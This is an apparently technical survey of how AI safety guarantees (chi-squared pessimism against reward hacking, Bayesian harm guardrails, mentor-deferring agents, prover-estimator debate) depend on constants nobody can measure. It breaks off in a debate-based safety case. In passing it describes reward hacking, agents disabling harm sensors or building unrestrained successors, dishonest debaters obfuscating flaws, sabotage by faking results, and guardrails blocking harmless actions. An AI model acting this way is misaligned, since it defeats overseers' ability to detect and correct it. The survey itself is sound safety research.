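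The weights exactly maximize the average score minus β times half the χ² divergence from the base model. The usual KL penalty instead gives weights proportional to e^(score/β), which can be far more extreme. Suppose the base model writes a certain answer once in a million times, the reward model gives it a score of 1, and all other answers score 0. For β = 0.05, the KL weights make this answer e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely relative to the others, and the resulting policy writes it 99.8% of the time. The χ² weights make it 21 times as likely as before, so the policy writes it about once in 48,000 times. Rejection sampling from the KL policy can also take on the order of 485 million samples, compared with about 20 for the χ² policy.

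The case for χ² goes back to χPO, a 2024 method that adds a χ² penalty when training a language model on people's preferences. The paper that introduced it showed that a policy with a KL penalty can miss the optimal guarantee for every choice of β. Huang and colleagues achieve the same result as χPO through sampling alone, without its training step. But the caution of the χ² version means it almost never returns the one-in-a-million answer, even if that answer is really as good as its score.

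### A wrong guess about C or ε

The formula β = ε/√C uses both unknowns. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that, for the optimal guarantee, β "must be chosen based on potentially unknown parameters". Suppose a user assumes that C is 10 and ε is 0.01, and therefore sets β to 0.003. The table gives the three terms of the bound for different true values of C and ε, ignoring constant factors.

| True values | √(C · ε²) | β · C | ε²/β |
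|---|---|---|---|
| C = 10, ε = 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| C = 1,000, ε = 0.01 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.03 |
| C = 10, ε = 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 3 |

If C is really 1,000, the middle term is 3 and the bound is useless. With the right β, about 0.0003, each term would have been about 0.3.

Huang and colleagues reply that their method is still an improvement, because no choice of N gives best-of-N the optimal guarantee in general, even when C and ε are known. They add that for any fixed β, more sampling cannot push the shortfall in performance above the bound. This helps in practice, since users can use as much computing time as they like without having to find the point where more samples start to hurt. But if the bound on the shortfall is 3 on a scale from 0 to 1, it guarantees nothing, because the shortfall can never exceed 1.

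The theorem still gives this user a bound relative to the base model, because it holds for every comparison policy at once, including the base model itself, for which C is 1. The three terms are then 0.01, 0.003 and 0.03, so the method does at most about 0.04 worse than the base model, apart from constants. A user who underestimates C may miss a much better policy, but this bound continues to hold.

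A wrong ε is more dangerous. If ε is really 0.1, the last term is about 3 for every comparison policy, including the base model, so the theorem no longer rules out the method doing much worse than the base model alone. To show with 95% confidence that ε² is at most 0.0001 for one prompt, people would have to judge about 30,000 of the base model's answers and find no scoring errors. An average over many prompts is easier to estimate, but it can hide a prompt on which the reward model is badly wrong.

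### Experiments with known answers

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K (grade-school math), MATH (competition problems), and the college math and chemistry questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They used four reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters and small base models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. For each prompt they generated about 20,000 answers and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them. The table shows how much each method changed Mistral-7B's accuracy relative to using no reward model. Both methods had a budget of 8,192 samples, and InferenceTimePessimism used the best β.

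| Task and method | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ArmoRM (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, InferenceTimePessimism | +4% | +25% | +57% | +53% |
| GSM8K, best-of-N | −12% | +22% | +58% | +64% |
| MATH, InferenceTimePessimism | +10% | +46% | +130% | +91% |
| MATH, best-of-N | −20% | +47% | +133% | +102% |

With the weakest reward model, OASST, best-of-N did worse than using no reward model, while InferenceTimePessimism still gained a little. With the largest reward model, best-of-N did better. Across all 44 combinations of task, base model and reward model in the paper's tables, InferenceTimePessimism was ahead in 28, best-of-N in 15, and they tied in one. Many of the differences are within the margin of error.

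ArmoRM's scores help explain why best-of-N performs well with it. On a GSM8K problem that Huang and colleagues examined, ArmoRM gave its highest score to a correct answer. With enough samples, best-of-N then always picks a correct answer, and caution can only lower accuracy.

The comparison also favors InferenceTimePessimism because the researchers tuned β but left N at 8,192. They report that best-of-N performs similarly when N is well chosen, as their theory predicts for answers that are either right or wrong. Sriraman and Block (2026) go further in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* and write that tuned best-of-N mostly did better, with higher accuracy or fewer samples. Block worked on both papers.

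The researchers tried a range of values for β and reported the best one, rather than calculating β from C and ε. They could identify the best value because they knew the correct answers. For Mistral-7B, InferenceTimePessimism lost less accuracy than best-of-N at large N over a fairly wide range of β, but avoiding the loss completely usually required tuning. At small β, accuracy also dipped when N was too small for the algorithm to accept any answer, because the program then fell back on best-of-N.

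A developer can tune in the same way on questions with known answers and then use the chosen β on similar questions. The accuracy of the winning setting will look better than it is, because luck helps decide which setting wins. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) measured this effect by choosing among ways of sampling and selecting answers on sets of 150 questions. A 95% upper bound on the error rate failed about 4% to 7% of the time for a setting fixed in advance, but up to 22.5% of the time for the setting that looked best on the same questions.

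There is little evidence for tasks without a correct answer. Huang and colleagues ran one test on 128 open-ended prompts, with another language model as the judge, and the results were too noisy to show whether either method was better.

### Measuring coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study a more detailed measure of coverage, the coverage profile, in *The Coverage Principle*. For each N, the profile is the share of a good policy's answers that the language model is at least N times less likely to write than the good policy is. If the model is about 1,000 times less likely to write the good answers on 20% of prompts, and under 10 times less likely on the rest, the profile at N = 100 is 0.2.

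Chen and colleagues prove that when a program can check whether an answer is right or wrong, the profile determines how well best-of-N works. With on the order of N samples, the success rate falls short of the good policy's by an amount proportional to the profile at N. In the example, about 100 samples per prompt would leave roughly 20% of prompts unsolved.

This also lets developers measure coverage. They can draw N answers to each of many math or programming problems and count the problems for which at least one answer passes the check. If 10 out of 100 answers to a single problem are correct, they can estimate C at about 10 for that problem.

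But where a program can check answers, it can also pick the right one, so the developer doesn't need a reward model. The measurement is useful only to the extent that the checkable problems resemble the ones the system will face later. For essays, advice or conversation, no program can recognize the good answers. Calculating the profile would then require the good policy's probability for each answer, which nobody has. Chen and colleagues state that the profile cannot be estimated in general for this reason. An exception is a model that learns from a larger "teacher" model, because the teacher's probabilities are available.

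One might try to bound the profile with a quantity that developers already track. They prove that the profile at N is at most

KL / (ln N − 1),

where KL is the divergence between the good policy and the model. The model's average surprise at held-out texts, called cross-entropy, gives an upper bound on KL that developers can estimate. The resulting forecasts can be absurd, though. For a KL of 5 and a shortfall of 0.1, the rule calls for about e⁵⁰ samples, or 5 billion trillion. KL also tends to grow with the length of the text. When Chen and colleagues trained models to find paths in graphs, KL rose in proportion to the length of the answers while coverage stayed the same. In another run, KL kept improving during training although coverage got worse.

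They therefore suggest a different way to choose among saved versions of a model. For each version, the developer counts how often each rival gives a held-out text at least N times the probability that this version gives it, then picks the version whose highest count is lowest. This uses only known probabilities, and in the graph task it picked better versions than KL did. It finds a version with relatively good coverage, but a developer who wants to set β still doesn't learn C.

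### Adapting to each prompt

Since C and ε vary from prompt to prompt, a fixed N or β will be wrong for many prompts. Several recent methods adapt to each prompt, mostly by using the scores.

Some methods choose N to save computing time. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats each new answer as a box that costs money to open and contains a prize equal to the answer's score. Its stopping rules need no prior knowledge of how the scores are distributed. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) also weighs the expected gain in score against the computing time of more samples. It defines a reward model as a function that gives preferable answers higher scores. This definition rules out reward hacking, so the choice of N balances score against computing time and leaves out the term √(N · ε²).

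Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the type of penalty instead. Their method estimates from the highest scores for a prompt how densely the answers crowd near the maximum, and sets a number α between 1 and 2:

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ is the estimated crowding and κ₀ is a reference value. At α = 1 the penalty is KL, and at α = 2 it is χ². If top scores are rare, the method stays close to KL and pursues them. If many answers score near the top, it moves towards χ². In tests with up to 1,024 samples on math, multiple-choice questions and open-ended instructions, best-of-N eventually got worse and InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher true rewards than InferenceTimePessimism without the later decline.

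However, κ depends only on the scores, so accurate and inaccurate reward models get the same α if they produce the same scores. In the main experiments, κ₀ was the median of κ over all prompts, so half of the prompts fall on the cautious side however good the reward model is. The user still has to choose the penalty's strength, which plays the role of β. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that κ₀ and the number of top scores used for the estimate require validation, and that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 samples.

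Disagreement between reward models could provide some evidence of their errors. But *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that organizations typically train only one reward model per domain, and cites earlier work in which combining several reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. The paper instead proposes a form of pessimism that works with a single reward model.

Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate, the probability that the chosen answer beats one sampled from the base model. They argue that average true reward may mean little when people only ever compare two answers. The reward model's error is then the share of pairs of base-model answers that it ranks wrongly, which a developer can estimate by asking people to compare such pairs. Under this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, though a large N still leads to reward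 hacking. By the same measure, InferenceTimePessimism can do far worse than the best method.

Their remedy is simple. Instead of the top answer, the algorithm returns a random one from the top 1/M of the sample. With M = 10 and 1,000 samples, it picks at random among the best 100. Its regret in win rate is at most

O( E_M + M · (share of pairs ranked wrongly) + 1/N ),

where E_M is the part of the comparison policy that remains out of reach if no answer may become more than M times as likely as under the base model. Increasing N now only helps, but the user has to choose M. If the reward model ranks 1% of pairs wrongly and the comparison policy makes its answers 10 times as likely as the base model does, M = 10 brings the bound to about 0.1. If the policy makes them 1,000 times as likely, M = 10 leaves 99% of it out of reach and M = 1,000 raises the middle term to 10, so the bound is useless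 either way.

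## Bayesian harm bounds: a guarantee that needs the prior weight of the true theory

A guardrail allows or blocks a single proposed action. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask whether a guardrail can carry a guarantee when nobody knows exactly how the world works. They propose keeping many theories of the world and judging each action by the highest probability of harm under any theory that is still plausible. If the true theory is among the plausible ones, the actual probability of harm cannot be higher than that. But the guarantee requires a plausibility threshold, and the right threshold depends on how much weight the true theory had before any data came in.

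### The worst case among plausible theories

In this setting, a theory gives a probability for every possible next observation and a probability of harm for every action. The system starts with a prior, a set of theory weights that add up to 1. After each observation, it multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory gave that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. The new weights are the posterior.

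Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote misses a danger if the member who is right is in the minority. The most worried member's estimate can't be too low, but some members' theories fit the evidence so badly that they should not count.

To decide which theories count, the system ranks them by posterior weight. A theory belongs to the plausible set if

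its weight ≥ α · (total weight of this theory and all those ranked above it),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The table shows four theories' judgments of one action.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Weight divided by running total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.2% |
| C | 0.08 | 0.08 | 30% |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 90% |

With α = 0.1, only A and B are plausible, and the guardrail's estimate is 0.2%. With α = 0.05, C is also plausible, and the estimate rises to 30%. With α = 0.01, D is plausible too, and the estimate is 90%. The ordinary Bayesian estimate, the weighted average over all theories, is 4.3%. If D is true, it is about 20 times too low.

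### Why the true theory rarely drops out

The proof follows the reciprocal of the true theory's weight, 1/weight. Each observation multiplies this number by

(weighted average of the probabilities that all theories gave the observation) / (probability that the true theory gave it).

The denominator is the actual probability of each observation, so it cancels in the average over all possible observations. The numerators add up to at most 1, so the reciprocal does not grow on average.

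Suppose the true theory is that a coin is fair, and a rival theory gives heads a probability of 75%. If both theories start with a weight of 1/2, the reciprocal of the true theory's weight starts at 2. Heads lowers that weight to 0.4 and raises the reciprocal to 2.5. Tails raises the weight to 2/3 and lowers the reciprocal to 1.5. Since heads and tails are equally likely, the average reciprocal after one toss is still 2.

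By Ville's inequality (1939), a positive quantity that does not grow on average has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price. If such a rise were more likely than δ, an investor could expect to profit by buying at the start and selling at that price. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight.

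Since the running total in the definition never exceeds 1, every theory with a weight of at least α is in the plausible set. Therefore, if

α < δ · P(true theory),

where P is the prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at all times. At every step and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm in the plausible set.

The observations don't have to be independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it observes next.

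The bound on the weight cannot be improved much. Suppose the true theory gives the first observation a probability of 1%, a rival theory gives it 100%, and both make identical predictions about all later observations. If the true theory's prior weight is small, there is a 1% chance that its weight drops to about a hundredth of its prior value. The weight then never recovers, because later observations favor neither theory. The two theories may still differ on how much harm an untried action would cause.

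### How small α has to be

If the true theory has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million) and δ = 0.01, then α must be below 9.5 × 10⁻⁹.

A user who doesn't know the true theory's prior weight might set α to 0.001. If there are 2²⁰ theories with equal prior weight, the plausible set then starts with only 1,000 of them, and the true one is almost certainly missing. The guardrail may allow a fatal action before the evidence has moved the true theory up the ranking. The theorem limits the probability of failure to α / P(true theory), but here that limit is over 1,000, and it guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

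With α below 10⁻⁸, however, the set can include more than 50 million other theories even if one theory holds half the posterior weight, and any one of them can block an action. Some may be far-fetched, such as the theory that a plant will run normally until someone first opens a certain valve, and then explode. Only opening the valve would refute this theory, and the guardrail blocks that action. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, since simple theories that wrongly predict harm may be consistent with any amount of data. The theorem does not limit overcaution, because a guardrail that blocks every action also satisfies it.

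Many theorists favor a simplicity prior, which gives a theory weight 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the theory. Each additional bit of K then halves the largest valid α.

| Shortest program for the true theory | α must be below about (δ = 0.01) |
|---|---|
| 10 bits | 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 bits | 10⁻⁸ |
| 40 bits | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1 kilobyte (8,000 bits) | 10⁻²⁴¹⁰ |

To choose α, the user therefore needs an upper limit on the complexity of the truth, but data give only a lower limit. If the evidence is strongly against every theory shorter than 1,000 bits, the truth is probably longer than that, but it could be 2,000 bits long or a million. SafeOpt's users have the same problem with the norm. The weights also depend on the programming language, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, see no clear criteria for choosing one.

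Two other bounds in the 2024 paper do not use α. One multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its probability of harm, takes the highest product and divides it by δ · P(true theory). This bound still requires the true theory's prior weight, and it is often useless because it exceeds 1, the maximum for any probability. With the numbers above, a theory with a posterior weight of 1/2 and a harm probability of one in a million is enough to push it above 50.

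The other bound applies to independent observations from a fixed source. The guardrail finds the theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability as its estimate. After enough observations, this estimate is never too low, but the theorem does not specify how many are enough, so the user cannot tell when the protection begins.

A small α can also help the guardrail prevent sensor tampering. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when a sensor records harm. As long as the sensor works, both make the same predictions, so no amount of data favors the theory about actual harm. If an agent disabled the sensor, the theory about recordings would predict no harm. With a small enough α, both theories probably stay in the set, and the guardrail can block the tampering before it first happens.

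### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulated bandit, a game with ten actions. Each action has up to ten features, which the agent knows. An action's average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and individual rewards vary around that average. If a reward exceeds a certain limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The most rewarding actions are therefore often the most dangerous, as when profit conflicts with safety. All 1,024 possible lists have the same prior weight. An episode lasts at most 25 steps.

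A guardrail blocks every action whose estimated probability of an explosion is above a limit C. In 10,000 episodes per setting, its behavior depended strongly on α. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and the agent often died. With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail using the ordinary Bayesian average, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more.

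Since the true list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, the theorem requires α below about 0.00001 for δ = 0.01, and it guarantees nothing when α is above 0.001. The researchers could calculate these limits because they had written down all the possible lists and drawn the true one from them.

A separate test without blocking measured how often the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. For larger α, this happened much more often than the theorem requires, but mainly because of the safer actions. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger. A developer who looked only at the overall success rate would miss these underestimates.

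The experiment also included a guardrail that used the true theory. It prevented nearly all deaths when C was small, but not at C = 0.1, because the limit applies to each action separately. Over 25 actions, a 10% risk per action adds up to a 93% chance of an explosion. To keep the risk for the whole episode at 1%, C has to be about 0.0004. For a system that takes a million actions, C would have to be about 10⁻⁸, and the guardrail would allow an action only if every theory in the plausible set put the action's risk below that.

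### When no theory is true

If the true theory is missing from the system's set, its prior weight is zero and no positive α satisfies the condition. This violates realizability, the membership assumption that Bellman completeness also implies. The guardrail still produces estimates, but they are no longer guaranteed to be high enough.

Bengio and colleagues give an example with a fair coin and two theories, one that favors heads and one that favors tails by the same amount. Suppose the theories put the probability of heads at 75% and 25%. Each head then triples the odds in favor of the first theory, and each tail divides them by three. The lead switches between heads and tails forever, so the posterior keeps swinging from near-certainty in one false theory to near-certainty in the other. After 10,000 flips, a lead of 100 is typical, which gives odds of about 10⁴⁷ to 1.

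If heads counts as harm and α is 10⁻⁸, the theory that favors heads drops out of the plausible set once tails is ahead by 17. The guardrail's estimate of the risk is then 25%, when the true risk is 50%. A smaller α only postpones this, because the lead eventually exceeds any limit.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows that Bayesian learning may not settle on the theory closest to the truth, even when there is a single closest one. In the paper's simplest experiment, half of the data points have a random input between −1 and 1 and an output that is pure noise around zero. The other half lie exactly at (0, 0). The learner considers polynomials of up to degree 50 and falsely assumes that the noise is equally strong everywhere.

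The correct curve, a flat line at zero, was in the learner's set of models and had substantial prior weight. But the posterior shifted to increasingly complex models as data accumulated, and predictions were poor. The same method worked very well without the points at (0, 0), which lie exactly on the correct line. A weighted mixture of false models can assign the data a higher probability than any single model in the set does, so the posterior need not concentrate on the best one.

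Grünwald and van Ommen propose weakening the evidence by raising each likelihood to a power η below 1. With η = 0.4, the value their method chose in this example, evidence of 1,000 to 1 counts as only about 16 to 1. The best η depends on the unknown truth, so their algorithm, SafeBayes, estimates it from the data. SafeBayes predicted far better than the standard method. Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how often such failures occur in real data. For a guardrail, a lower η would make it harder for false theories to take nearly all the weight from the others, but it cannot add a true theory to the set.

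Another reply is to make the set so broad that it must contain the truth. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses a universal prior, which gives some weight to every environment that a computer program can simulate, including random ones. This makes realizability much more believable, but no computer can calculate the exact posterior. The true theory's prior weight is now positive but still unknown, and it may be like those at the bottom of the table above.

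Imprecise probability replaces single numbers with ranges, or a single prior with a set of priors, and plans for the worst case among them. In the coin example, the theory "heads has a probability between 25% and 75%" is true of a fair coin, and a guardrail that used it would report a risk of 75%. The user has to choose a range wide enough to include the truth but narrow enough that the guardrail doesn't block too much. For future work, Bengio and colleagues suggest a related approach that derives bounds from partial theories describing only what matters for a decision, so that no single theory has to describe the whole world correctly.

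In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a neural network to approximate the Bayesian posterior and using it as a guardrail. They bound the probability that training produces a dangerous network by the product of two numbers, the largest share of dangerous networks at any level of training loss before training and the factor by which training can raise that share. They argue that both are small. However, the theorem measures danger by the posterior's own predictions, not by the actual state of the world. They write that whether the posterior recognizes the relevant hazards is "not settled by our theorems".

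### Agents that defer to a mentor

A guardrail that blocks every action is useless, but an unsure agent can ask for help instead. The imitation learner of Cohen and colleagues does this using the same kind of plausible set, in which each theory is a model of a human demonstrator. The 2024 proof adapts their proof. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 60% and 40%, and another gives 80% and 20%, the learner takes the first action with probability 60% and the second with probability 20%. It asks the demonstrator to choose the remaining 20% of the time.

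With probability at least 1 − α / (prior weight of the true model), the true model always stays in the set. The price of a small α is more questions. If the learner asks with probability q at a given step, then the expected sum of q³ over all steps is at most

(number of actions) · (24 / prior weight + 12) / α³.

For two actions, a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰ and α = 10⁻⁸, this is about 5 × 10³¹, so the theorem would allow the learner to ask at every step of any practical run.

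The learner did far better in a toy example where a travel agent chooses restaurants for three demanding clients. With 531,441 possible models and α = 10⁻¹⁴, it asked roughly 487 times in 32,768 steps, or about 4% of the times a client wanted a restaurant. No client left in any of the 20 runs. For real applications, Cohen and colleagues say they cannot offer general guidance on estimating the prior weight, and that realizability is often infeasible.

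Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that can do better than its mentor, which an imitator does not aim to do. The agent collects the most probable models of its environment until they cover a fraction β of its posterior, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. It lets the mentor act when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when the worst-case value of every policy is zero.

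Their theorem covers any event E that has not happened yet, provided that a program can detect it within certain limits on time and memory. Consider a model that matches the true environment until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, experience cannot distinguish this model from the truth. As long as it is among the models the agent considers, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or calls the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time without the mentor is at most

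(1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the prior weight of the true environment and c is the weight of the model with the zero-reward ending relative to it.

The main appeal of this result is that the designers do not have to describe E. But the theorem does not specify c or w, and how close β must be to 1 depends on their product. If c · w is 2⁻³⁰, a failure probability of 1% requires the agent to consider models that cover all but about one part in 100 billion of its posterior.

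Cohen and Hutter reply that the factor w is less of a problem than it appears. If the mentor acts for the first N steps, the posterior after that can serve as the new prior, and the true environment may then have a large weight. This works well when the wrong models soon make bad predictions, but slowly when most of them agree with the truth for a long time. It doesn't help with c, because the two models always make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. The theorem on performance guarantees only that the agent does at least as well as the mentor in the limit, and doesn't bound how long this takes.

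Ebtekar and Cohen remove w from the safety condition and prove a rate of learning. Real rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from something new and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times so that the agent can learn. If

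L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the agent never causes E before a mentor does. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E. C is a constant that does not depend on the event, and the theorem states only that it exists.

A user could upper-bound K(E) by writing a program that detects E, but could then use that program to block E directly. The user has to guess how complex the disasters that nobody has thought of might be, but a single L covers every event up to a given complexity, whether or not anyone has listed it.

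Choosing a huge L as a precaution makes the learning guarantee very weak. The main terms of the bound on the agent's average squared shortfall, compared with a single mentor, are

(4 · (L + 2)² · ln(1/w) + 6 · (L + 1)²) / T^(1/3)

after T steps, so the prior weight w reappears here. With L = 1,000, which covers only events with K(E) + C below 10 bits, and w = 2⁻²⁰, the bound falls to 0.01 after about 2 × 10²⁹ steps. Each further bit of complexity doubles L and multiplies this time by 64. These are upper bounds, and a real agent might learn much faster, but the agent in the theorem is not computable, so nobody can run it to find out.

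Even a correctly chosen L does not distinguish harmful novelty from useful novelty. If the mentors cannot achieve a superhuman result, the condition that prevents disasters of the same complexity also stops the agent from achieving that result. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, and that a mentor who took over later might be unable to stop it.

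## Debate: a guarantee that needs stable arguments and converged training

Most of the methods above need someone who can recognize a bad result, at least in a sample of cases. Debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check directly. One system gives an answer and defends it, a second looks for mistakes, and a human judge settles a small part of the dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proves that one set of debate rules rewards correct answers. The theorem assumes that the arguments survive small errors in their parts and that training ends close to the best possible play. A later protocol builds the first condition into the rules, but nobody yet knows how to establish the second.

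### Flaws that nobody can find

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Suppose an AI system submits a large change to a program, and a critic objects that one function returns a wrong value. The system traces the function step by step. The critic disputes one step, which calls a library, and the system cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the documentation describes a different version. The judge then only has to check which version the program uses, not understand the whole program.

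In such a recursive debate, the author splits a claim into subclaims, the critic picks one, and they repeat this until a person can judge the remaining claim. A critic with unlimited computing power can always pick a false subclaim, but a real critic may be unable to. Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose the author claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. Both systems can use a fast test to find out that the claim is false. But the author divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The critic would have to factor the number to pick a false subclaim, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

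### The prover and the estimator

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the critic's job from finding the flaw to estimating probabilities. The prover, Alice, answers the question and splits her claim into q subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how their errors are correlated. Alice then picks the subclaim to continue with and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

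In each round, a random draw from Bob's probabilities decides which subclaims count as true, and an agreed rule combines them into a verdict of 0 or 1 on the current claim. Alice receives

stakes · direction · (verdict − Bob's earlier probability for the claim),

where the direction is +1 if she called his earlier probability too low and −1 if she called it too high. Bob loses whatever she gains. If he gave a claim 30% and his probabilities for its parts imply 80%, Alice gains half the stakes on average, provided she called the 30% too low. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities.

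With the ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one. This is consistent with his view that the whole claim is false. If Alice can't tell which range contains the factor either, she can't exploit his uncertainty, so the obfuscation barely helps her.

### Stable and unstable arguments

The same tactic can defeat a correct argument. If a claim depends on 100 true subclaims, Bob can assign each one a 99% probability of being true and still treat the whole claim as certainly false. Alice is right, but the largest error she can point to in his probabilities for the subclaims is one percentage point.

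The theorem therefore requires stability. A step of an argument is ρ-stable if, for every p and every way of making errors in which each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most p,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ · p.

Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 must be wrong to overturn the majority. If each is wrong with probability p, the average number of wrong ones is 66p, so the probability that 17 or more are wrong is at most 66p/17, however the errors depend on each other. This makes ρ about 3.9. If only 50 of the 99 studies support the drug, a single error overturns the majority and ρ is 50. For a proof with 99 necessary steps, ρ is 99.

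Setting ρ = q is always valid, because the conclusion can change only if at least one of the q answers is wrong. But a large ρ makes the reward for honesty tiny. Stability means that if Bob is wrong about a claim by some amount, he must either contradict himself or be wrong about some subclaim by at least 1/ρ of that amount. His error can therefore shrink by a factor of ρ^d over d rounds, so the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. With five rounds, ρ^d is 1,024 for ρ = 4 and about 310 million for ρ = 50.

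### What the theorem guarantees

If Alice can solve every subproblem and her argument is stable, honest play earns her at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. Conversely, for every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob of limited size who holds her average payoff to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small error that the user chooses. Put together, these results describe a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob plays his best response. Choose a number t. If solvability and stability each fail on at most a share t/ρ^(d+1) of questions, and training ends within that same amount of the equilibrium payoffs, Alice gives wrong answers less than 5t of the time.

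For t = 0.01, ρ = 4 and five rounds, the theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers. But it requires that stability fail on at most t/ρ^(d+1) of questions, or about one in 410,000. The requirement is this strict because an honest Alice earns only 1/4,096 more than one who is always wrong, and heavy losses on rare questions can outweigh that advantage. Showing with 95% confidence that stability fails this rarely would take about 1.2 million questions in a row without a failure.

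Bob can also be enormous. His size is of order q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η², where n is the length of the question in bits. With ten subclaims per step (q = 10) and the numbers above, that is about 5 × 10²² · n operations, many of which may consult Alice. With 99 studies (q = 99), the factor 2^(3q) alone is about 10⁸⁹. These are upper bounds, and a much smaller Bob may be enough. The proof's procedure for constructing Bob needs the correct answers, so nobody can run it, and training has to find him some other way.

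Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that debate needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Without stability, an honest Alice may lose, but a good enough Bob still keeps a dishonest Alice's payoff low. Developers can therefore judge from Alice's payoff whether training has worked, much as GOLF's user can compare promised with actual rewards. This check assumes that Bob plays well. It also requires many debates, since measuring a payoff of 1/4,096 to within a tenth of its value takes about 22 billion by Hoeffding's inequality, though fewer if payoffs vary little.

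An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. Three later coauthors found the error and corrected the definition in the July 2026 version.

### Checking stability inside the debate

Those three and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice also commits to an answer for every subclaim. Bob solves a standard optimization problem to calculate ρ from these answers and the rule that combines them. If ρ exceeds a limit set in advance, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues there.

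If Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support the drug when most do not, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 26% chance of picking a false one. In general, his chance of finding a false claim is at least 1/ρ per round, and his chance of exposing a false answer over a debate of d rounds is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, running about 3,070 debates gives a 95% chance of catching a false answer. Checking the full tree of 99 subclaims per step would take 9.5 billion human judgments.

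This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the older one holds only on average. Honesty is also the best strategy whatever the opponent does. The user now sets ρ as a limit. If it is too low, Alice loses even when she is right, because none of her arguments is stable enough. If it is too high, the user needs more debates. Neither mistake lets more false answers through, as long as the number of debates matches the chosen ρ. The user must still assume that the combining rule is correct and that people judge the final subclaims correctly.

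Li and colleagues also show that no protocol can avoid this requirement if it only puts questions to human judges. When every step of the argument tree has a ρ of at least 4, a checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least about 920 human judgments for five rounds. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single system that proves its answers to a verifier. In one version, the result must hold even if a small share of the human judgments are wrong. By Li and colleagues' comparison, tolerating errors in 5% of the judgments implies a ρ of at most about 20, so this condition is a stricter form of stability.

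### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The system works in an offline data center for, say, 12 hours at a time and returns something like a research paper. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as faked results. Developers train the system through prover-estimator debate and keep training it while it is in use.

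The argument has four links, and each depends on at least one constant.

| Link | Constant | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|
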